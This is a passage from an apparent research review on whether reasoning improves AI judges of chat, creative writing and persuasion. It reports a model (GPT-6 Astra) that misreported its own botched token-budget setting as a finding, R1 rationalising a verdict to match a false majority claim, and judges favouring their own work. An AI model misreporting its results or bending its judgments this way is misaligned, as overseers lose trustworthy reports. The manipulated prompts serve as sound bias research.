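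*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier, 2016) tested the theory with the choice-blindness trick. Participants answered reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments, then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't recognise it, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected the argument they had given minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong, so they were not just being harder on other people's arguments. The same people judged the argument more accurately when they thought it wasn't theirs.

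Hall and colleagues suggest that their moral survey worked in a related way. The experimenters offered no arguments for the reversed opinions, so participants persuaded themselves.

The theory explains why a delay did not improve the philosophers' verdicts, while an article and a discussion changed what students chose for lunch. But researchers have tested it mainly on problems with right answers, where a good explanation can end the argument, and moral disagreements seldom end that way. Mercier and Sperber also accept that discussion among people who already agree tends to make their views more extreme. Discussion probably corrects moral verdicts best when somebody in the group disagrees and can point to a fact or an inconsistency the others have missed.

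### Order and framing in models' moral judgments

Language models also change moral verdicts when only the wording changes. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several chat models with samples of Americans on realistic dilemmas. The models preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. A model with this bias could answer "no" to both "Should she report her colleague?" and "Should she keep quiet?", and so give opposite advice about the same situation.

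The researchers compared versions of a model with and without fine-tuning and traced both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They also compared models with people, but they did not compare short reasoning with long, so their results don't show whether more thinking would make the two answers agree. The philosophers' results are a reason not to assume that it would. A model might notice that the two questions are equivalent if its reasoning restates the choice neutrally, but it might equally use the extra length to defend "no" in each case.

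*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) would make the second outcome unsurprising. It models people as acting much as language models do, by completing patterns learned from their culture. Most social behaviour then follows implicit norms that people can't easily put into words, and being rational means meeting a community's standards for justifying oneself. If that is right, longer reasoning should make a verdict easier to defend to a particular audience, without necessarily making it independent of the wording. Putting both wordings of each dilemma to the same model at several reasoning budgets, and counting the contradictory answers, would show whether longer reasoning also makes verdicts depend less on wording.

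## AI judges comparing two answers, with and without reasoning

Researchers have run similar experiments on AI judges that compare two answers, switching the judge's reasoning on and off and testing whether its verdict stays the same when the answers swap places. These experiments provide the best evidence that reasoning improves judgment, although most of the improvement is on answers that a judge can verify.

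### How a benchmark scores a judge

RewardBench, a standard test of AI judges, consists of 2,985 comparisons. In each, the judge sees a user's request and two responses, one of which is labeled as better. The judge gets a point for picking that response and half a point for a tie, so random guessing scores about 50%.

The comparisons fall into four categories. Chat has 358 pairs of responses to everyday requests. Chat Hard has 456 pairs in which the difference is harder to see, and many of them are trick questions where the more appealing response doesn't do what the user asked. Safety has 740 pairs, mostly about whether a model should have refused a request. Reasoning has 1,431 pairs, each with a correct and a faulty solution in mathematics or programming. Nearly half the benchmark therefore tests for factual errors, and a judge could rank higher by getting better at mathematics without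 any change in its taste.

The Chat comparisons come closest to pure judgments of quality, but they are easy. They resemble Hume's comparison of Milton with Ogilby, in which one writer is clearly better. Even a small model answering without reasoning gets about 95% of them right, which leaves little room for reasoning to help.

### Where thinking improved the verdicts

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Users can switch thinking on or off in these models, so the study compares the same judge on the same items with and without thinking, as the first test of correction requires. The study presented every pair of answers in both orders.

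Thinking raised the largest model's average accuracy over the four categories from 79.1% to 89.7% and used only 1.8 times as much computation. The table gives each model's accuracy without and with thinking.

| Category | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
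| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

The team also tried other ways to improve judgments made without thinking. Seven worked examples raised the largest model's average by 4.5 points but took about eight times the computation. Pooling several quick verdicts, the control for noise, took three times the computation and raised the average by only 0.9 points, so the effect of thinking evidently wasn't just due to cancelling noise.

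For the largest model, Reasoning and Chat Hard account for almost 90% of the total gain. In Chat, thinking added one point, as did pooling quick verdicts. The two smaller models gained much more in Chat, so thinking can help a weak judge with everyday requests. But the largest model did better than either of them without thinking, so their errors probably came from difficulty following the comparison rather than from poor taste.

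The changed verdicts show the same division. In Chat Hard, thinking corrected 22.5% of the largest model's verdicts and turned 4.0% from right to wrong. Reversing the same number at random would have corrected about 10.5% and turned 16% wrong, so this result clearly passes the third test. In Chat, thinking corrected 19 of 716 verdicts and turned 13 wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a smaller test across 23 languages, accuracy in Chat was 94.0% without thinking and 93.9% with it, while accuracy in Reasoning rose by 20 points.

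Whether the Chat Hard result counts as a correction of taste depends on what misled the judge. Jayarao and colleagues describe the category as a mixture of subtle differences in reasoning, trade-offs between correctness and style, and ambiguous cases. A judge that chooses an elegant response to the wrong question is biased towards polish, but it can find the mistake by rereading the request. Thinking seems able to overcome this bias when the judge can check the response against an instruction, which is more encouraging for judging essays with a set question than for judging poems.

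On safety, however, a rubric (a written list of criteria) worked better than thinking. The rubric raised the largest model from 84.2% to 95.3% with its thinking switched off, and the middle one from 71.6% to 84.5%. The smallest model, which was close to guessing, did slightly worse with it. A judge can't work out by reasoning which refusals a developer considers excessive, so it has to be given that information, much as the models predicting grades needed other students' results.

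### Training a judge to reason

Turning on a model's thinking mode uses whatever reasoning the model has already learned. Developers can also train a judge specifically to reason about comparisons. RM-R1, J1 and DeepSeek's generalist reward model, all from 2025, were trained this way. Unlike older reward models, they write out an assessment before giving a score or verdict.

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. In a typical set-up, the judge writes several separate chains of reasoning about the same pair of answers. Each chain that ends in the labelled verdict earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. A common method called GRPO then compares each chain's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$, and divides by the standard deviation $s$:

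$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Training makes chains with a positive $A_i$ more likely and chains with a negative one less likely. If five of eight chains reach the labelled verdict, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so those five each get an $A_i$ of +0.77 and the other three get −1.29. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair. So if a bias toward polished answers decides the verdict in all eight chains, training on that pair won't weaken the bias, though training on another pair might.

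Better scores after this training don't show that reasoning corrects taste on its own. The labels contain information about what people prefer, so the judge can learn new weights from thousands of verdicts, just as it could by fine-tuning without reasoning. The reward also depends only on the verdict, so a chain of reasoning that reaches the labelled answer for a silly reason gets the same reward as one with a good reason.

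After training, a judge can also use more computation by producing a longer chain of reasoning or more chains. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of AI judges, attributes significant improvements in accuracy and fairness to longer reasoning that includes steps such as reflection and exploring alternatives. It also describes judges that sample many verdicts and combine them. For the Qwen3 judge, combining verdicts helped little, and the gains by category suggest that longer chains work best when the answers contain something to check.

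### When an explanation hides a slight preference

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that asking an AI judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score often made the score less accurate. The reason lies in how a model produces a score, which starts with assigning a probability to every score it could give. People usually see only the most probable score, the mode, but a program can also calculate the mean, which weights each score by its probability.

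Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge scores two answers separately.

| | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5% | 55% | 40% | 7 | 7.35 |
| Answer B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 7 | 6.80 |

The judge leans towards A, which is visible in the means but not in the modes, because the modes are equal. If the judge first writes that each answer is "solid but unremarkable", it may then put 98% of the probability on a score of 7 for both, and the lean disappears.

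The researchers had GPT-4o and three small open models score responses from 1 to 9, with and without a brief explanation before the score. The responses came from RewardBench and from MT-Bench, which contains chat responses that people have compared. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, and ties account for nearly all the difference. When GPT-4o scored without explaining, its modes tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the better response in 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so using the mean on these pairs should raise accuracy by 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.0.

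Explanations narrowed the spread of scores. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. When judges scored responses separately and the mean was taken, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across the four judges, though by only 0.6 for GPT-4o. When judges chose directly between two responses, GPT-4o did better on RewardBench without an explanation (90.5% against 88.6%), but the three small models did better with one. The researchers think small models find it hard to compare two texts at once, so they gain more from the explanation than they lose from the narrower spread.

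These results seem to contradict those of Jayarao and colleagues, since writing explanations before separate scores lowered accuracy even on mathematics and code. The most likely explanation is that the two teams tested different kinds of reasoning. Qwen3's thinking is long enough to work through a problem and find the faulty step. When a model without that training writes a brief comment, it may commit itself to a verdict before it has checked anything. The Qwen3 judges also gave only a final choice, which may have hidden slight preferences when they judged without thinking. But pooling quick verdicts should have recovered some of that information, and it gained less than a point.

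In the weighting model, taking the mean combines the verdicts the judge might have given, whereas an explanation commits the judge to one of them. Averaging over many separate explanations might restore the lost spread, but Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test this. They also measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons where all the human raters agreed. This makes the answer key reliable but leaves out the cases in which slight preferences matter most. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) points out that human ratings also vary, so a single score from an AI judge loses information about them. For example, if a third of readers prefer B, a judge that is 98% sure of A misjudges how divided readers are, even though it picks the answer most of them prefer.

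*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied when AI judges explained their verdicts, rather than how long the explanations were. Two open models judged whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria, and wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. The study measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. In five of eight settings, the judges were most accurate when they gave the verdict first and the critique afterwards.

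A model writes in order, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't have changed the verdict. Judges that gave the verdict first recognised more of the criteria that answers met than judges that wrote the critique first, but caught fewer of the criteria that answers failed to meet. Writing the critique first therefore made the judges stricter and, in most settings, less accurate. Critiques that came second also supported the verdicts more consistently, as one would expect of reasons written to fit a decision.

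The team then used the judges' scores to train other models. Verdict-first judges produced the best results in 12 of 16 comparisons, and their advantage was clearest with the weaker judge. The researchers suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weak judge's verdict. Many of the criteria concern facts, and the standard comes from other AI models, so these results are only indirect evidence about human taste.

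### Order, length and the opinion of the crowd

The second test of correction is whether irrelevant changes still affect the verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a way to measure this that many later studies have used. The experimenter records a judge's verdict, makes a change that shouldn't matter and asks again. The change might be swapping the order of the answers, padding the worse one or adding a note about who wrote each.

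With thinking switched on, the largest Qwen3 judge became more consistent on average under every change that Jayarao and colleagues tried. The share of verdicts that stayed the same rose from 83.4% to 91.3% when the order of the responses was swapped, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when the worse response was padded. The researchers tested padding only on pairs whose better answer could be verified. Some of the verdicts that still changed probably did so by chance, because the judge's output was partly random and could have differed even on identical input.

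In Chat, however, consistency across the two orders was 95.25% both with and without thinking. When the researchers added a label saying that ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert had written a response, thinking made the judge slightly less consistent in both Chat and Chat Hard. The gains in both accuracy and resistance to bias came mostly from comparisons where the judge had something to check.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested larger judges on four collections of human preferences and on factual questions in four subjects. It compared DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model from the same family, and compared Llama 3.3 with a version trained to reason like R1. In one experiment, the prompt falsely claimed that most people favoured the worse answer.

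On the preference collections, this claim lowered V3's accuracy by an average of 32.5 points and R1's by 20.5. Llama lost 36.5 points and its reasoning version lost 28. The researchers conclude that reasoning did not improve robustness, but by their own figures it helped moderately in both families. Even so, R1's accuracy on one collection fell from 73% to 37%, so it sided with the imaginary crowd on most pairs. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, lost only 7 points on average, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned.

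R1's transcripts show how longer reasoning can let a bias affect the verdict. The model usually began by assessing the answers independently, then considered the claim about the majority, and gradually changed its criteria until they supported the majority's choice. The reasons it finally gave looked like its own. Similarly, the women who wrote about a poster's colours gave them new weight afterwards, but the pressure on R1 came from outside.

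Both DeepSeek models also favoured whichever answer came second. V3's accuracy was 34.5 points higher when the better answer came second, and R1's was 11 points higher. The researchers suspected the models treated the earlier text as preliminary reasoning and the later text as a conclusion. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers, the preference for the later one grew stronger. V3 reacted similarly, so training to reason can't be the whole cause.

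Small differences in this study deserve little weight, because V3's accuracy on one collection ranged from 54% to 70% between experiments even with no bias planted. The effects of the imaginary crowd are mostly larger than that 16-point range. The researchers also tried to reduce these effects by adding three kinds of instruction to the prompt, then measured the judges' accuracy with the false claim still in place. The table shows the average accuracy of five judges.

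| Instruction | Preference pairs, % correct | Chemistry questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 50 |
| Check your own reasoning for bias | 57 | 58 |
| Warnings about specific biases | 66 | 48 |
| Five worked examples | 74 | 54 |

A general instruction to reflect did best in chemistry, where a judge can find the right answer by checking, but it beat the worked examples by only four points. On preferences, the judges did better when the prompt named the bias or showed examples of resisting it. The 74% score needs some caution because it is higher than the 64% the judges scored before the researchers added the false claim. The crowd in these prompts always favoured the worse answer, so a judge could score well simply by choosing the answer the crowd rejected.

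### Judges that prefer their own work

A judge that favours its own writing is biased only if that writing isn't better. Strong models often write better answers than weak ones, so their preference for their own answers may be partly correct. Measuring this bias therefore requires an independent standard of quality, usually human judgment. Adding an author's name to a response doesn't measure it, because a judge can favour its own style without any label.

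Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. The finding makes it less likely that this bias will disappear as models improve, though greater capability isn't the same as longer reasoning. One possible reason for the bias is that a model favors the same qualities when it judges as when it writes.

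AI judges can also overrate AI work simply because they haven't examined the part that is flawed. In a test on freelance projects described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, an AI judge's scores were almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8 by human evaluators' standards, although it ranked the models in the right order. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that a judge has to open the project and inspect the geometry to catch this. Thinking for longer about the picture wouldn't reveal the fault, because the evidence is in another file.

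Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested recent models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October 2026 round of 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

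Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. These were among the strongest reasoning models available, so the ability to reason at length doesn't prevent self-preference. The study didn't compare different amounts of reasoning, so it can't show whether more thinking reduces or strengthens the bias. Epoch's employees set the standard, and they might prefer their own style of work. Such a preference is a less convincing explanation for the misread experiment, where the mistake was factual and the model had all the information it needed to notice it.

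## Judging creative writing

The stronger AI judges had little room to improve on everyday chat comparisons, and thinking helped mostly with answers they could check. Creative writing is a harder test because readers can strongly prefer one of two stories even when neither contains a mistake.

### A benchmark with the mistakes removed

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tries to test taste on its own. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts in eight genres, including poetry, fiction, advertising copy and product manuals.

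Two creative-writing teachers designed the tasks, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every task. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the task. Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the response was creative enough to publish, and a 2 meant it was competent but predictable. Each annotator had passed a test in criticising sample texts and completed eight hours of training, which included practice on 50 examples and group discussion of disagreements.

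The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators ranked the texts the same way, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not very different. The length rule was evidently loose, because the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A judge could therefore gain some points by choosing the longer text.

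Under the two-out-of-three rule, the annotators' own rankings match the labels at least two-thirds of the time. New readers might match the labels less often because the team selected pairs on which these annotators agreed, so the true agreement ceiling is uncertain.

### Fourteen general-purpose judges

Ying and colleagues asked 14 language models to pick the better text in each pair for its creativity, style and emotional resonance. Average accuracy was 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best English score, 68.7%, came from Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length. OpenAI's o3, set to high effort, scored 48.1%. The correlation between the models' reasoning ability and their accuracy was 0.08, and the researchers concluded that reasoning gives judges no systematic advantage.

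The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. With only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The models also differ in much more than reasoning. The paper's "standard" group includes two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, so its two groups don't cleanly separate reasoning judges from the rest.

The lowest scores are more informative than the average. A judge choosing at random would score about 50%, but o3 scored 42.0% on the 600 Chinese pairs, almost four standard errors lower. If the order of the texts didn't cause this, o3 had consistent preferences that conflicted with the annotators'. In the weighting model this is bias, so averaging more attempts would lower the score further.

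Most of the judges share a bias on English scripts. Thirteen of the 14 scored below 50% on them, and o3 scored 21.7%, compared with 72.0% on English poems. There were only about 23 pairs of scripts, so each score is imprecise, but nearly all the judges erred in the same direction. One possible reason is that the annotators' guidelines for scripts asked about stage directions, sound effects and props, while the judges' instructions mentioned only general qualities, and a judge can't discover through longer reasoning that it should give weight to props.

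### One reward model's 81.8%

The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* gives a much higher figure, 81.8%, for reward models that write out their reasoning, but this is the English score of a single model. The table shows all seven reward models in the study.

| Reward model | Reasons before choosing? | English, % correct | Chinese, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6 | 55.6 |
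| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8 | 73.3 |

All three RM-R1 models learned to reason towards labelled verdicts, but two scored between 50% and 63%. In English, the better of those two was level with RM-Mistral-7B, which returns a score without reasoning. Something other than reasoning must explain why the third did so well. The reasoning and non-reasoning reward models also learned from different preference data, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of training.

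The 81.8% may be wrong. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report 59.8% for the same model on the same benchmark. In their table, another reasoning reward model, RRM-7B, scored 44.7%, and the best model of any kind scored 63.2%. Part of the gap between 81.8% and 59.8% could come from how each team ordered the texts, since Xu and colleagues found that swapping the order changed the model's accuracy by up to 11.9 points on other tests.

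The original table also shows signs of copying or rounding mistakes. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which two different models would almost never produce. For English scripts, every score except the 85.9% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 22 or 23.

Ying and colleagues use the 81.8% score to argue that judging subjective quality may require intermediate reasoning, though they also say that reasoning gave the general-purpose judges no advantage. Both claims could be true if reasoning helps only after a model has learned what readers like. But the first claim depends almost entirely on that one score, which is doubtful. Testing the claim would require two judges trained from the same model on the same preference data, one with reasoning and one without.

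Other comparisons of reward models have produced conflicting results. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned about stories matched expert labels 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a conventional reward model. *RMGAP* (2026) found that a conventional reward model scored 67.7% on writing, while one that generates its assessment as text scored 62.4%. The researchers suggest that long texts vary so much in phrasing and format that they distract models that generate their assessments as text. In both studies, the models also differed in ways other than whether they reasoned.

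### The same judge with thinking off and on

Switching thinking on and off in a single model avoids most of these problems. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, using 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench and showing the model each pair in both orders. Accuracy was 61.6% without thinking and 63.9% with it, a difference of about six pairs, which is too few to distinguish from no effect. On RewardBench's mathematics and programming pairs, thinking had raised the accuracy of a much smaller Qwen3 model by 19 points.

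A rubric didn't help Qwen3-32B either. It lowered accuracy by about a point without thinking and made almost no difference with thinking. GPT-5.2, a newer model, scored 52.7% without a rubric and 57.2% with one. Thinking did worse on scientific surveys, where it lowered Qwen3-32B's agreement with human rankings from 57.3% to 39.0% for structure and from 61.8% to 45.5% for content. The surveys covered only 41 topics, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result gives no reason to expect that thinking helps with long texts in general.

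*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) came closer to the matched comparison that Ying and colleagues' claim requires. The team trained Qwen3 judges of five sizes on pairs of stories posted on Reddit. Some judges learned to reason before choosing, and others learned to give only an answer. The labels came from a larger judge that the team had trained on about 21,000 pairs to predict which story received more votes. That judge gave only an answer and matched the votes on 79% of new pairs, so a model can learn a good deal about a group of readers' taste without reasoning.

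At every size, the judges trained to reason matched the labels more often than those trained only to answer. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the labels from 60.0% to 83.2%. The comparison between the two groups is the best evidence that reasoning helps a model judge fiction, but their training methods also differed, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The labels are also another model's judgments, which only approximate the Reddit voters' preferences.

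The reasoning judges' advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers used the judges to train writers. In seven of eight matched settings, the larger judge rated writers higher if they were trained by judges that didn't reason. But the larger judge didn't reason either, and may have shared those judges' preferences. A different AI judge showed no clear preference between the two kinds of writer. It compared 80 pairs of their stories and chose the one from the writer trained by a non-reasoning judge 42 times.

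High ratings did not guarantee good stories. In one setting, a writer was trained with an answer-only judge, and 94% of the stories from its highest-rated version began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time may miss this repetition, but anyone who read ten of the stories would notice it.

### Stories by models that reason

Reasoning might instead improve the writing. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* tests this with 60 pairs of stories, each story about 500 words long. It makes three comparisons, including two that used GPT-5 at different reasoning budgets. Each comparison has 20 pairs, one for each of 20 premises, most of them from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. The table shows how often the seven readers and the AI judges preferred the reasoning model's story.

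| Comparison | Readers' votes | 95% interval | AI judges' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic budget, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43–78% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high budget, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 46–81% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 against DeepSeek V3 | 42.9% | 27–58% | 95% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | | 98.3% |

All three intervals include 50%, so the readers may have had no overall preference in any comparison. The DeepSeek pair is the better test of the effect of reasoning, because R1 and V3 were trained from the same base model, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many undisclosed ways. Raising GPT-5's budget from about 7,800 reasoning tokens to 11,600 increased its share of the votes by only 2.9 percentage points.

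The intervals are wide because 140 votes on 20 pairs contain much less information than 140 independent votes. If one of GPT-5's stories is unusually good, it may win all seven of its votes, and a reader who dislikes GPT-5's style will vote against it in pair after pair. Even if readers had no such leanings, the study could reliably detect only preferences at least about 13 points from an even split, and differences between two comparisons of at least about 18 points. More pairs would help, and so would more readers, because in most comparisons the votes varied more between readers than between pairs.

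The September 2026 version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reported a statistically significant preference for GPT-5, with intervals of 53% to 70% and 56% to 73%. The November version estimated wider intervals from the same percentages, and the preference was no longer significant.

### What counts as an error when readers disagree

Pairs of readers chose the same story 51.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They agreed most about which story showed more empathy and least about which was more complex. The September version lists three possible explanations for the low agreement: differences in taste, a rubric that can't separate stories of similar quality, and noise. The November version argues that the cause is differences in taste. Its main evidence is that, for six of the seven readers, judgments of a particular quality, such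 as engagement, closely tracked their overall choice.

This pattern would also appear if readers picked a favourite first and then gave it credit for everything else. No reader saw the same pair twice, so the study can't show how often readers would have changed their minds. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. If every vote were a coin toss, all seven would agree on about one pair in 60, so three is only a little more than chance would produce.

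The majority verdict of these seven readers is a poor standard for judging a single pair. The reliability of their combined verdict, averaged over the five qualities they rated, was 0.33, which is roughly the correlation to expect between their verdicts and those of seven similar readers. An AI judge that disagrees with a four-to-three majority may agree with another panel of similar readers, so if longer reasoning moved it towards this majority, that would not clearly be a correction.

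The 98.3% and 55.2% figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not necessarily mean the AI judges were wrong. If each reader had a 60% chance of preferring GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge meant to match the majority should choose GPT-5 every time, even though 40% of the votes would go to the other story. The GPT votes fit this explanation, because the statistical model showed no sign that GPT-5's advantage varied from pair to pair. The judges could still be wrong about the size of that advantage. They scored GPT-5's stories about half a point higher on a five-point scale, which is a large difference given how divided the readers were.

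The DeepSeek pairs give better evidence of bias. Readers tended to prefer V3's stories, but the AI judges chose R1's in 19 of 20 pairs and agreed with the majority of readers in only 30% of them. In one of the pairs on which readers were unanimous, all seven preferred V3's story, and one complained that R1's took too long to reach the premise, but the judges preferred R1's. This is the closest the study comes to showing a clear error of judgment.

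Part of the bias may come from sentence length. The judges gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But readers also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences. Sentence length also can't explain the DeepSeek result, because R1's sentences were about as long as V3's.

One of the five judge configurations reasoned before scoring, which allows a small test of whether reasoning reduced the bias. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B scored the ordinary model's story higher in 3 of 300 comparisons. With reasoning, it did so in 29 and gave more ties. Its preference for the reasoning models' stories fell from 90.2% to 77.7%, closer to the readers' 58.0% on the same qualities.

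That may be a correction, or it may be added noise, which would also move a strongly biased judge towards 50%. On the older collection of stories, where readers agreed more, reasoning slightly lowered the same judge's correlation with human ratings, from 0.58 to 0.56. It improved the ratings of narrative complexity (from 0.57 to 0.66) and worsened the other four. Complexity may be the easiest of the five to put into words, which would fit what happened to people who analysed their reasons for liking a jam or a poster. The differences are small, so this explanation is tentative.

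### Do judges prefer predictable prose?

A judge might also fail because it doesn't detect what readers notice. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an AI judge's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings. Of 11 qualities, only elaboration had a rank correlation above 0.30, and the correlation for surprise was 0.01. In the weighting model, such a judge has the wrong values for surprise, and possibly the wrong weight too, so giving surprise more weight would only add noise.

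Judges might even prefer stories they can predict. The training that turns a language model into a chatbot makes its writing more predictable, and might also teach it to favor predictable writing when it judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Every copy wrote stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

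To measure how predictable a story was, they had another model read it and record the probability $p_t$ it gave to each token before seeing it. The story's surprise score is

$$S = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. For stories $x$ and $y$ with lengths $L_x$ and $L_y$, they then modelled the judge's probability of choosing $x$ as

$$P_x = a + b\,(S_x - S_y) + c\,(\ln L_x - \ln L_y).$$

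A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held constant.

The writing became more predictable with training, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and about 24% for Zephyr, but the judges' preferences hardly changed. When the researchers asked which story was better, $b$ went from −0.057 to −0.069 for OLMo-2 and from +0.024 to +0.076 for Zephyr. For a typical pair, the final OLMo-2 judge favored the more predictable story by less than 3 percentage points. Ten writing prompts are too few to rule out that training increased the preference by as much as about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

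Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which model judges scored text higher than people did when the text was easy for the models to predict, so the question is still open for larger models. But the psychological depth study also counts against the idea that judges favor predictable text. The reasoning model's story was less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges, in all 60 pairs, and the judges still chose it in 59.

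A taste for predictable prose wouldn't necessarily be an error either. In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality for the judges to compare. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its writing less predictable. Adding randomness did, but some stories stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that the next line says has not existed for centuries. The researchers rated eight pairs themselves, without knowing which method had produced each story, and preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs.

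Training had a much larger effect on how the judges interpreted the question. The researchers tested each judge by pairing stories with copies that had their words scrambled. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but when asked which was more creative, both untrained models passed and every trained one failed. Most of the trained judges tended to choose whichever text came first, and one Zephyr judge chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". These judges gave a one-letter answer with no reasoning. Reasoning first might well have prevented this particular failure, because scrambled text is easy to recognize on rereading.

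## Judging how persuasive an argument is

Persuasion can be measured by the change in readers' opinions. But a judge who is asked whether an argument is persuasive could be assessing whether it is sound, whether it will change the minds of a particular audience, or whether it has changed the judge's own mind.

Suppose an essay arguing for a ban on electric scooters relies on an invented death toll. The essay is unsound, but it may still shift readers' views by a point on a seven-point scale if they don't check the figure. A judge that knows the figure is false will underestimate this effect if it assumes that readers know too. Longer reasoning could therefore improve a judge's assessment of soundness but worsen its prediction of how readers will respond.

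### When more thought separates strong arguments from weak ones

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s to explain when the quality of an argument matters. Elaboration is their term for thinking about the content of a message. People who are able and motivated to elaborate take the central route, in which their opinion depends on the thoughts the arguments provoke. People who are distracted or uninterested take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Most people use both routes to some degree.

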